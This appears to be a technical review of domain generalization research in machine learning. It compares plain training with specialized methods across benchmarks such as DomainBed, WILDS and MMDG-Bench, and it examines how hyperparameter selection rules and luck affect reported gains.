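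The later version, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz presented at the ICLR conference in 2021, adds five methods and reports results from 58,000 networks. None of the five beat CORAL, whose lead over plain training grew to 0.9 points. The rankings were also unstable. On Terra Incognita, MMD was the best of nine methods in the first version, at 49.3%, and the worst of fourteen in the later one, at 42.2%. Changes to the code may explain some of this, but the first table would still have been a poor guide to choosing a method for a new camera.

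Both versions state that no method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the three selection rules. But in the later version's table, CORAL averaged 65.0% and plain training 63.2% when the researchers chose settings by holding out one training domain at a time. None of the improvements was statistically significant at the 5% level in a t-test, but with only three repeats, such a test can easily miss a real advantage of about a point. The two datasets of digits also dilute any average advantage. On the other five datasets, CORAL leads by 1.3 points under training-domain validation. The later version therefore recommends using either plain training or CORAL.

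### Why the baseline was strong

In the first version of DomainBed, plain training also beat the best published results for special methods on all four datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list, by between 0.8 and 2.0 points. They suspected four reasons. They had used a bigger network, ResNet-50, where most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18. They had also used strong data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and colour changes) and tuned the settings carefully. For Rotated MNIST, they had used all the digits, where the usual version of the dataset has only 1,000.

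None of these reasons is related to domains. The later version measures two of them. ResNet-50 added 3.7 points on average, and augmentation added 0.5. The digit datasets use a different network, so they could not gain from ResNet-50. On the other five datasets, the bigger network added about five points, roughly four times CORAL's lead. A researcher who compared a special method on ResNet-50 with an old plain-training result on ResNet-18 could have seen a large gain even if the method had no effect.

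Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that their result does not refute the earlier work. Their review lists more than thirty published methods, most of which they did not rerun, and some might beat plain training if they received the same improvements. The later version of their paper includes RSC, which had seemed to beat plain training. RSC suppresses the features that a network relies on most, which forces it to find other evidence. Its inventors had reported 87.8% on PACS, also with a ResNet-50, but in DomainBed it scored 85.2%, compared with 85.5% for plain training. The 2.6-point drop from the reported score could come from the tuning, the selection rule or the implementation, and the benchmark results are not enough to tell which.

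### Improving plain training itself

Scores on these datasets did rise after 2020, and much of the rise came from techniques that pay no attention to domains. The most effective of them is weight averaging. Ordinary training keeps the weights from a single step, either the last one or the one with the best validation score. Weight averaging keeps the mean of the weights $\theta_t$ over many steps:

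$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t$$

*SWAD* (2021) averages the model's weights over a stretch of training, chosen with validation data to exclude steps where the model has begun to overfit. It attributes the benefit to the flatness of the loss around the averaged weights. Suppose the training loss rises as $a(\theta-\theta_0)^2$ near its minimum, and a new domain has the same loss curve with its minimum shifted by $\delta$. The trained model then has an extra loss of $a\delta^2$ in the new domain, so the same shift adds less loss when the minimum is flat and $a$ is small. Averaging tends to land in flat regions because the weights at different training steps scatter around the bottom of a valley, and their mean lies nearer the middle.

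*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) combined weight averaging with other improvements to plain training. It trained until validation accuracy stopped rising, whereas DomainBed stops after a fixed number of steps. It then retrained on all the data, including the validation examples. It also started from newer pretrained weights and trained the new final layer alone for a few hundred steps before adjusting the rest of the network. The loss was still the ordinary average error.

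On the five datasets without digits, ERM++ averaged 68.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for plain training, 64.5% for CORAL and 66.9% for SWAD in the same table. CORAL's figures come from DomainBed, whose later version implies 63.3% for plain training on these datasets. The better run of plain training therefore reduces CORAL's lead from 1.3 points to 0.3. When Teterwak and colleagues removed one component of ERM++ at a time, accuracy fell by 3.0 points without weight averaging, 1.3 without the newer pretrained weights and 1.2 without retraining on all the data. Removing any other component lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

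Special techniques add much less to this baseline than to the old one. The table shows three cases, in percentage points. MIRO keeps features close to the pretrained network's, and DIWA averages the weights of many separately trained networks.

| Added technique | Gain over older plain training | Gain over ERM++ |
|---|---|---|
| MIRO | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| SWAD | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| DIWA | 3.8 | 0.4 |

SWAD's gain in the last column is measured against ERM++ without the retraining, because SWAD needs the validation data. SWAD and DIWA add little to ERM++ because it already averages weights. MIRO works differently, but most of its gain also disappears.

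ERM++'s lead over its best competitor depends on the pretrained weights it starts from. MIRO with SWAD, the best combination of special techniques on the old baseline, scored 68.1% from older pretrained weights. ERM++ was nearly as accurate from those same weights, at 67.6%, without an extra term in the loss.

Accuracy on new domains depended heavily on the pretrained weights. In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conjectured that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, performance on new domains depends mainly on ImageNet accuracy. Teterwak and colleagues found a counterexample. A ResNet-50 trained by a heavily tuned recipe scored 80.4% on ImageNet, 4.3 points more than the standard weights, but after ERM++ training it averaged 4.3 points less on new domains. With a vision transformer, a larger kind of network, the average ranged from 65.3% with ImageNet pretraining to 78.6% with DINOv2, which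 learned from 142 million unlabeled images. That 13-point difference is far larger than any produced by a special loss in DomainBed.

Some of that improvement may come from pretraining on images like those in the tests, rather than from generalization to new domains. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images that resembles the data behind many large models, for copies of the test images. Of the 200 images they took from each dataset, they found near-exact duplicates for 8% of those from Office-Home, 9% from PACS, 7.5% from DomainNet and none from Terra Incognita. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 96.1% on PACS with no further training, and ERM++ training raised this by 0.1 points. On Terra Incognita's camera-trap pictures, CLIP alone scored 23.1%, and ERM++ raised it to 59.5%. The sketches in PACS are a new domain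 for a network that has seen only ImageNet photographs, but hardly for one that has seen much of the web. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from weights learned without labels and testing each trained model on several domains. It warns that information about the test data can leak even under DomainBed's protocol, through the ranges from which researchers draw the settings.

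Weight averaging may also succeed because the average includes weights from early in training and so stays closer to the pretrained weights. Teterwak and colleagues argue that the pretraining data often resemble the test domain more than the fine-tuning data do. A network fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs, for example, should benefit from retaining what it learned about photographs in pretraining. Their experiments do not separate this effect from the effect of flat minima.

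### Video, sound and vibration

DomainBed covers only still images, and papers on later methods for other kinds of data again reported steady gains. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested such methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, released in May 2026, compares plain training with eight specialized methods on six datasets and 95 combinations of training and test domains, for which they trained 7,402 networks. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, chose the settings with the highest accuracy on the training domains, and then trained that version with two more random seeds.

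On sentiment analysis, where the model judges from a speaker's words, voice and face whether an opinion is positive, plain training averaged 65.63% and the best of the eight special methods, MOOSA, averaged 66.60%. Four of the eight did worse than plain training. MOOSA beat plain training on only one of the two tests, where the test data were Chinese, and was slightly behind on the other.

Fault diagnosis was an exception to the marginal gains that Dong and colleagues report for their benchmark overall. In this task, the model identifies defects in a motor from its vibration and noise, and each domain is a different operating condition, with speeds from 5 to 30 rotations per second. Plain training averaged 69.90% and MOOSA 78.23%. MOOSA led in all four test domains, by 6.8 to 9.1 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

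MOOSA also trains the network on tasks that need no labels, such as reconstructing the features of one input from another. The networks for fault diagnosis are small and, unlike those for video, do not start from pretrained weights. Perhaps these tasks help most where pretraining has not already taught the network useful features, but Dong and colleagues did not test this.

The best method also changed from task to task. On EPIC-Kitchens, a dataset of cooking actions filmed in three kitchens, a method called MBCD reached 64.87% with video and sound, compared with 59.78% for plain training. On the motors, MBCD came last at 69.14%, slightly below plain training. Its lead on EPIC-Kitchens depended on the network, and fell from 5.1 points to 0.7 when Dong and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with transformers.

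On a dataset of actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters, the best method scored 2.0 points higher than plain training, while repeated runs had standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.6 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because these runs reused settings that had already been chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also repeated the hyperparameter search, so their estimates include the variation it adds.

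Dong and colleagues acknowledge that ten random trials may miss a method's best settings. They argue that this cannot have produced the small gains, because it handicaps plain training just as much. But ten trials cover a space of three settings much better than a space of six, so methods with extra settings are likely to end up further from their best. Giving every method the same number of trials is still sensible, since a developer with a fixed tuning budget faces the same problem. The results show how well a method performs at that budget, and may understate how well it could perform with more tuning.

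### Changing the loss or changing the network

Special methods usually change only one part of training. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, September 2026) tested whether such changes work better together. The task is to identify a phone owner's activity, such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs, from three seconds of motion-sensor data. The new domain was either a dataset from another research group or a new position on the body, such as the shin after training on the thigh, waist and upper arm. Napoli and Borin combined 13 training objectives, five ways of initializing the weights and four versions of the architecture, on four basic networks. With all settings and three seeds, this came to 410,400 experiments.

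Changing only the objective achieved little, as in DomainBed. None of the 12 alternatives was significantly better than plain training in either kind of test, and several were significantly worse on new datasets. ERM++ came closest, but its 0.8-point gain on new datasets was not significant. These networks started from random weights, so ERM++ had no pretrained knowledge to preserve. Its small gain fits the view that much of its success on images comes from preserving that knowledge, though the data and networks also differ in other ways.

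Changing the network helped more. A modification called DDG, which builds the network's filters for each input from a set of learned templates, gained 1.4 points on new datasets. The best combination on new datasets, ERM++ with DDG, raised accuracy from about 67.6% to 70.5%. The best combination on new body positions added pretraining on unlabelled sensor data to these two and raised accuracy from about 47.6% to 52.5%. In one of the four networks, a transformer, ERM++ gained 2.3 points on new datasets, DDG gained 5.7, and the two together gained 9.5.

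The winning margins are somewhat overstated, because picking the best of 260 combinations partly rewards luck. Napoli and Borin chose the settings within each combination by accuracy on the training domains, but they ranked the combinations by accuracy on the test domains. All ten of the leading combinations on new datasets included DDG, which is harder to attribute to luck. The evidence for DDG is therefore better than the evidence for any particular combination.

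Napoli and Borin also looked for the best time to stop training. For combinations that changed all three parts, checkpoints chosen on the training domains achieved 53% of the best checkpoints' gain on new datasets and 26% on new body positions. They identified the best checkpoints by taking the highest of 100 test scores from each run, so some of the missing gain is again luck that no selection rule could recover.

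### How far equal tuning can settle the question

A benchmark with equal tuning can show that a reported advantage disappears when plain training gets the same network and number of trials, but not that a method fails in general. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say of their own result that a broad claim that some algorithm does not beat plain training is impossible to prove, because it doesn't specify an exact setting.

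The method AND-mask, for example, updates a weight only when the training domains agree on which direction to move it. Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *SAND-mask*, ran it on DomainBed's seven datasets, where it averaged 65.5%, about a point below plain training. They also ran it on Spirals, an artificial dataset with 16 domains that AND-mask's inventors had used in their first tests. There AND-mask scored 88.0% and plain training 45.8%, with settings chosen on the training domains in both cases. Their refinement of the method averaged 64.6% on DomainBed and 49.2% on Spirals. AND-mask evidently can remove a spurious correlation when the data fit its assumptions and there are many domains. DomainBed's datasets have at most six domains, and nobody designed the photographic ones around a correlation that reverses.

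Equal scores could therefore mean that the special methods fail to find the stable features, or that the datasets contain little for them to correct. An average over datasets cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the second is plausible for PACS, where the picture itself identifies the object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned the tasks, asking why anyone should expect a network that has seen only photographs to recognise cartoons when the easiest solution would be to collect and label a few.

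MMDG-Bench provides some evidence on whether plain training was as good as anything could be or merely as poor as every alternative. On the actions of humans, animals and cartoon characters, the best special method using video and sound reached 70.95%. A network trained on the test domain itself reached 92.81%, though that isn't a fair target for methods without such data. Dong and colleagues also tried CLIP on the same task, with no training on any of the three domains, and it reached 91.08%. With broad enough pretraining, much better performance was therefore possible without labelled examples from the new domain. On the kitchen videos, which look less like typical web images, CLIP reached only 32.95%, far below plain training.

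Training on more domains helped more than any special method in MMDG-Bench. Plain training on the kitchen videos scored 51.25% with one training kitchen and 59.78% with two, a gain of 8.5 points, while the best special method added 5.1 points to the two-kitchen result. For the motors, going from one operating condition to three raised plain training's score from 42.63% to 69.90%. Each added domain also brought more examples, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. They still give a developer with a limited budget a reason to spend it on data from another domain before trying another loss function.

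## Experiments on how settings are chosen

For every method and every hidden domain, DomainBed trains 20 versions with different settings and reports the score of only one. Scores can vary more between versions of the same method than between methods, so the rule for picking a version may decide which method ranks first.

### Three rules and their assumptions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing settings. For training-domain validation, they held back 20% of each training domain, pooled these examples and picked the version of the model with the highest accuracy on them. This rule makes sense if the new domain resembles the mixture of training domains.

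Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation simulates testing on a new domain. With three training domains, the researcher trains three models with the same settings, leaving a different domain out of each, then tests each model on its omitted domain and averages the results. The researcher then uses the settings with the best average to train a final model on all three domains. This method assumes that the training and test domains come from the same population of domains. It also requires several training runs for each choice of settings, and each trial model trains on one fewer domain than the final model.

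Oracle selection picks the version that does best on labelled examples from the test domain. A developer preparing for an unknown domain doesn't have such examples.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the weights, since one could count any weight as a setting. They therefore recommend that whoever proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings, and they call a method without such a rule incomplete. They also recommend that researchers label oracle results as such and limit access to the test domain, because without a limit one could train on the test data. They allow each method 20 queries for each hidden domain, one for each random draw of settings. Every run lasts a fixed number of steps and only its final checkpoint counts, so nobody can use the test domain to decide when to stop.

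Even with the limit, oracle scores may be too high because the test domain influenced the choice of settings, or too low because 20 draws missed the best ones.

### Colored MNIST under each rule

The selection rule matters most on Colored MNIST, where colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three domains. The table gives accuracies in percent from the first version of DomainBed. The last two columns show the 10% domain, where the colours are reversed and which invariant risk minimization (IRM) was originally tested on.

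| Selection rule | Plain training, average | IRM, average | Plain training, reversed domain | IRM, reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

When the reversed domain is hidden, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the pooled validation examples, and shape for at most 75%. Selecting by training-domain validation therefore favours a version of IRM that still uses colour over one that ignores it. IRM and plain training then both score 10% in the reversed domain, the same as a model that follows colour alone. Hiding either of the other two domains hardly tests invariance. If the 90% domain is hidden, colour matches the label 80% and 10% of the time in the remaining two, or 45% when pooled, so shape is the better predictor during training,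 and plain training scores 72.7%.

Leaving one domain out does worse still, probably because a dataset with three domains has too few for it. After the researcher hides the test domain and leaves out another, each trial model trains on a single domain, so IRM has nothing to compare. Suppose again that the 90% domain is hidden. A trial model that learns the colours of the 80% domain scores about 10% on the reversed domain, and one that learns the reversed colours scores about 20% on the 80% domain. A model that has learned nothing scores about 50% on both, so the rule favours settings that prevent learning. Consistent with this, the chosen versions of plain training scored 46.0% and 46.6% on the two ordinary domains, and those of IRM scored 49.3% and 49.5%.

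With oracle selection, IRM leads plain training by 35 points in Colored MNIST's reversed domain. This is only one of 31 test domains, but it adds 1.7 points to IRM's average over all seven datasets. That average is 69.2%, compared with 68.9% for plain training. Without Colored MNIST, IRM trails, at 69.0% against 70.7%. In the later version of DomainBed, it trails even with Colored MNIST included, at 66.9% against 68.7%.

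These oracle results are better evidence about IRM than its poor scores under training-domain validation, which could be due to the selection rule. On the other six datasets, IRM lost even though the researchers chose its settings with help from the test domain. Twenty draws may have missed better settings, but the search did cover strong penalties. DomainBed samples the penalty weight $\lambda$ uniformly on a log scale between 0.1 and 100,000, so on average one draw in six exceeds 10,000, and a set of 20 draws has a 97% chance of including at least one such value.

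### Where IRM's original settings came from

*Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) describes the settings behind IRM's original result on Colored MNIST. A random search over 50 trials had produced a network with 390 hidden units and a penalty weight of about 91,257, which takes effect only after 190 of the 501 passes through the data. The paper does not state which data the search used to score the trials. Scoring them by accuracy on the training domains could hardly have selected a penalty that large, because plain training reached 87.4% there and IRM only 70.8%. Shahtalebi and colleagues raise the same problem about when to switch from a weak to a strong penalty. They know of no sound way to choose the moment without a representative test set, which nobody has when the new domain is unknown.

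Ramé and colleagues also tried these settings on a version of Colored MNIST without the 25% label noise. IRM scored 82.2% in the test domain and plain training scored 91.8%, although the same settings had given IRM a lead of about 50 points on the noisy task. The penalty itself may be partly responsible, since in theory it can fail when a digit's shape nearly always predicts its label. In either case, a developer who did not know the noise level of the new task could not have known whether to use these settings.

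### How much luck can add

Selection can also create an apparent advantage where none exists. Suppose that 20 choices of settings are equally good, and that their measured accuracies differ only by luck, for instance in the initial weights or in the test images. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of them is expected to exceed the true accuracy by

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 20\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{19}\,dz \approx 1.87$$

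standard deviations. Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a single score lies below $z$. A quick check is that all 20 scores lie below $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^{20}$, which equals one half at $z = 1.82$. The bonus grows slowly with the number of trials, from 1.54 standard deviations for 10 trials to 2.25 for 50.

DomainBed's repeated runs give a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For plain training on PACS, the standard errors over three repeats are 0.1 points for paintings, 1.3 for cartoons, 0.0 for photographs and 0.9 for sketches. Multiplied by $\sqrt{3}$, these give standard deviations that average 1.0 point. A researcher who picked the best of 20 equally good versions for each hidden domain, and reported its score on the same data, could therefore expect about 1.9 extra points on PACS. Averaging over the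 four domains would not remove this bonus, because selection raises each of the four scores.

For comparison, CORAL beats plain training by 0.9 points in the later version of DomainBed, and in the first version plain training beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Luck alone could produce differences of this size if one method were evaluated on the test data 20 times and the other only once. A new method tuned on the test domain and compared with an old published figure for plain training may have had this advantage.

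In DomainBed, every method gets the same number of looks at the hidden domain, so much of the bonus from picking the best result cancels unless one method's results vary more. If two methods were equally good on average but had standard deviations of two points and one point, picking the best of 20 results would favour the more variable method by 1.9 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also choose settings using 20% of the hidden domain's images and report accuracy on the other 80%. This removes luck in the choice of images but not luck in training, because the reported accuracy comes from the same training run that was chosen. Retraining with the chosen settings from new initial weights would remove luck in training too.

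Training-domain validation avoids the upward bias because it doesn't use the test data to choose settings, but its results still vary a lot between searches. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, repeated a complete search of 100 candidate settings ten times on PACS. The accuracy of the chosen settings, averaged over the four domains, had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.2 points, depending on the search method and the selection rule. A single search is therefore weak evidence for a one-point improvement, whichever selection rule is used.

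### What oracle scores can show

Some researchers use oracle selection on purpose, and Ramé and colleagues defend it most fully. They point out that training-domain validation can reject an invariant model because the model ignores a clue that works in training. Models with equal validation accuracy can also behave very differently in a new domain, so training-domain validation cannot distinguish them and tends to favour weak penalties. Ramé and colleagues add that a sensible user would label a few examples from the new domain before relying on a model there. On this view, oracle scores show how well a method can perform once somebody finds a good way to choose its settings.

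The argument about Colored MNIST is correct. IRM's 65.2% in the reversed domain shows that a useful model was among the 20 candidates and that the other two rules did not select it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise accept oracle results as a way to study incomplete methods, provided the baseline gets the same access.

But a user who has labelled examples from the new domain can train on them as well as use them to choose $\lambda$. DomainBed's selection split contains about 500 images for an average PACS domain, enough to fine-tune the model further or at least to retrain its last layer. A fair test would compare an oracle-tuned method with plain training that also learns from these images, but DomainBed does not include that comparison.

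The results for Fishr, Ramé and colleagues' own method, show how much the argument depends on Colored MNIST. Fishr penalizes differences between domains in how much the loss gradients vary across examples. With oracle selection, it averages 70.8% on the seven datasets, and plain training averages 68.7%. With training-domain validation, the scores are 67.1% and 66.6%, so the lead falls from 2.1 points to 0.5. Without Colored MNIST, the lead is 0.6 points under both rules, so Fishr's small advantage on the other datasets does not depend on access to the test domain.

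Oracle selection remains common. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses DomainBed's version, with 20 random trials. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses oracle selection for Colored MNIST but training-domain validation for Office-Home, so its results on the two datasets measure different things. *PEER pressure* (2025) tunes settings on the test domain for its main results, but it also compares the methods using ordinary validation images and a validation set made by altering training images, and its method still beat the baselines.

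### Rules that leave the test domain alone

Validating on altered images is one of several ways to imitate a new domain without using the real one. Another is to validate on a domain that is in neither the training nor the test data, as *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning* does in some experiments. Each method works only if the imitation resembles the real shift.

Zaveri tested this in two stages, using small networks for images and, in the first stage, also for text. The first stage scored each choice of settings by its performance on left-out training domains, weighting the average and the worst domain equally. With the same search method, this lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) by 0.1 points on PACS and 0.3 points on product reviews compared with pooled validation. It also needed three times as many trial models.

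For the second stage, Zaveri developed a better rule on VLCS and Office-Home, where he examined the test results of all 64 candidate settings. The rule keeps the 16 candidates with the highest pooled validation accuracy and then chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\text{mean accuracy on left-out domains} - \text{standard deviation across those domains}$$

Zaveri fixed this rule before training anything on two further datasets, Terra Incognita and SVIRO, which shows the back seats of ten types of car. This matters because a researcher can fit a selection rule to a benchmark as easily as they can fit a model to one. The rule did better than pooled validation on five of the 14 test domains and worse on nine. Its average advantage, weighting the two datasets equally, was 0.097 points (95% interval −0.685 to 0.960).

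The rule's effect varied widely between domains, with a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location and a loss of 4.3 points on one car. By design, the rule's chosen settings always scored at least as well on the left-out training domains as those chosen by pooled validation, but this advantage did not reliably carry over to the new domain. A shortage of training domains does not fully explain this, because the rule lost an average of 0.25 points on SVIRO, which provides nine for each test. The interval still allows for a gain of nearly one point, which would be as large as most advantages reported for special methods.

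The rejected candidates often include better models. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026), selection on a held-out training domain passed over many models that did better on the new domain than the chosen ones. The accuracies are averages over five random seeds, so luck in training explains less of the difference than it would for single runs. But these better models can be identified only from the test results.

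Ramé and colleagues suggest choosing settings by calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rather than by accuracy alone. This should help on Colored MNIST, because a model that relies on colour cannot have the right confidence in both training domains, and this error can be measured without test data. But IRM's penalty already measures something similar, so the rule might miss the same failures.

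### Selecting for the worst class or group

In a related problem, the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions, or the researcher cares most about the group on which the model does worst. The natural choice is then the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data. Measuring this requires group labels, such as whether a bird stands in front of water or land.

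In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse model selection gets without these labels. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with 16 random trials per method and more than 10,000 trained models. On six of the datasets, they compared several rules for choosing when to stop training against an oracle that picked the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the oracle. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, and MetaShift of pictures of cats and dogs.

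| Checkpoint with the highest | Average loss, six datasets | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class the model handles worst, and computing it requires only class labels. It works well for choosing settings on CheXpert because one class is much rarer than the other. A model can have high overall accuracy while missing most of the rare class, which means poor accuracy for every group within that class. On MetaShift, which has a spurious correlation but no marked class imbalance, the choice of rule makes little difference.

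Selecting by worst-class accuracy therefore protects a neglected class, but it does not necessarily expose a spurious correlation. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule makes about as many errors on one class as on the other, so selecting by worst-class accuracy on the training domains would favour that rule, just as selecting by overall accuracy does.

With this selection rule and no group labels, some methods in SubpopBench clearly beat plain training. Plain training averaged 59.9% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, and DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data, averaged 66.2%. Almost half of this gain came from CheXpert, where DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. Balancing the classes did not help on datasets whose test groups were absent from training, a setting closer to domain generalization. Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group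 accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that for at least one class, a larger share of the model's predictions of that class were wrong. A hospital that selects models by worst-group accuracy may therefore get more false alarms.

Later work still depends on group labels, even for methods that train without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses them to choose the final checkpoint of every method it compares. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies its eight competing methods by the labels they need. Four, including DFR, need group labels for validation, and only plain training and two others need none at all.

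Even with the labels, researchers can't choose settings reliably if the validation set contains too few examples of the rare group. Delzer and Bender (2026) found this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* when they gave their validation data the same strong spurious correlation as their training data, as a hospital with few patients might have to do. With so few examples, a model can get the best score by luck. If 20 models each have a true accuracy of 70% on the rare group, the validation set contains ten examples of it, and the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to be about 94% accurate on average. Earlier evaluations often had plenty of minority examples for validation, which Delzer and Bender consider an artificial simplification that overstates how robust the methods would be in practice.

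## Shifts found in real data and the cases where special methods win

Researchers created many of the shifts in DomainBed by recolouring digits or by combining photographs and sketches in one collection. A method that fails on such data could still help with the shifts that ecologists and hospitals meet in practice. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether methods did help, using ten datasets whose domains were already part of the data.

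### Ten datasets from working applications

One of the datasets has 203,029 camera-trap photographs from 323 cameras, and the model has to identify animals in photographs from cameras that weren't used in training. In another, the model looks for tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, and hospitals stain and scan slides differently. The rest include satellite images from different years and regions, product reviews by different customers, and Python code from different projects.

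Koh and colleagues included datasets in WILDS only if the shift greatly reduced the accuracy of plain training. They left out several candidates, such as Amazon reviews split by year or product category, after finding that many of those shifts reduced accuracy only slightly. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can greatly reduce accuracy, but not how often they do.

Koh and colleagues also had to check that the shift had caused the drop. Wheat grows more densely in some countries than in others, for example, and dense wheat is harder for any model to pick out. They therefore trained a comparison model on a mixture that included fields from the test countries. It scored 63.3% on those countries, compared with 49.6% for the model trained without such fields, which suggests that the shift did matter. In New York police data on stopped pedestrians, the shift did not appear to be the cause.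 Accuracy varied greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training specifically on the worst-affected groups did not narrow the differences. They suspect that the data for those groups are simply noisier.

The table shows the scores, in percent, of plain training and three special methods on four of the tasks. The first column of figures gives the scores for plain training without the shift. The animal score is macro F1, which reflects both false positives and false negatives and gives rare species as much weight as common ones. The other scores are accuracies.

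| Task | Plain, no shift | Plain | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell treatments in new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Land use in later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

Plain training scored best on eight of the ten datasets, though on some of them its lead was within the variation between runs. On data from the new cameras, CORAL beat plain training by 1.8 points, and the standard deviation between runs of plain training was 1.3 points. The only large improvement over plain training was on a dataset of online comments, where GroupDRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

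A shortage of training domains is a less convincing explanation here than in DomainBed. The camera-trap model trained on more than 200 cameras, yet IRM scored less than half as high as plain training. In theory IRM may need even more domains, but few developers will ever have more than 200.

The selection rule is also unlikely to be the cause. Koh and colleagues chose settings on separate validation domains, such as cameras used for neither training nor testing. For their methods, this worked at least as well as validating on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the reverse in DomainBed when they held out domains for validation. Koh and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the number of domains, because images from different cameras resemble each other much more than cartoons resemble photographs.

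A model trained on satellite images from before 2013 correctly classified 55.3% of later images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. This gap appeared only in the later images, so a method that evens out accuracy across regions during training would have had no gap to correct.

### Accuracy on the line

On many datasets, whatever improves a model's accuracy on familiar data also improves it on new data, by a predictable amount. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, established this with more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They measured each model's accuracy on test data from the training distribution (in-distribution, or ID) and from a different distribution. After a transformation, the points for different models fell close to a straight line:

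$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point of accuracy is harder to gain. If $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data has about 78% on new data, and one with 95% has about 87%. Both models do worse on the new data, but a five-point gain on familiar data corresponds to a nine-point gain on new data.

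For the satellite images in WILDS, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation between 162 models. For the camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet and networks trained from scratch followed different lines, which accounted for 88.1% and only 53.6% of the variation, respectively. On several datasets, Miller and colleagues also varied the settings, the length of training and the amount of data from the same source, which moved models along the line but not off it.

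This pattern would explain many of the results in DomainBed. A special loss that only makes a network fit its data slightly more or less closely would move it along the line, as ordinary tuning does. Using a larger network would move it further. To show an advantage specific to new domains, a method has to score above the line, which means its accuracy on new data is higher than its accuracy on familiar data would predict. Miller and colleagues left open whether any training method could do this reliably.

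The tumour slides are an exception. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Much of this variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced but did not remove it. On this dataset, a comparison based on a few runs is therefore weak evidence, and that includes the one in the table above that puts CORAL 11 points behind.

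Invariance may also do harm on these slides. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) separated the errors of domain generalization methods into components and reported that making the features invariant across the training hospitals degraded their quality at unseen hospitals. On Colored MNIST, they found instead that most methods achieved invariance only on the training domains.

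### When better models do worse

The line can also slope downwards. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this effect by combining wrong labels with a spurious correlation. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had tied land use to region, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised all the training labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on the ordinary WILDS test images. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean and, though less closely, when networks trained on the wrong labels did not memorise them all.

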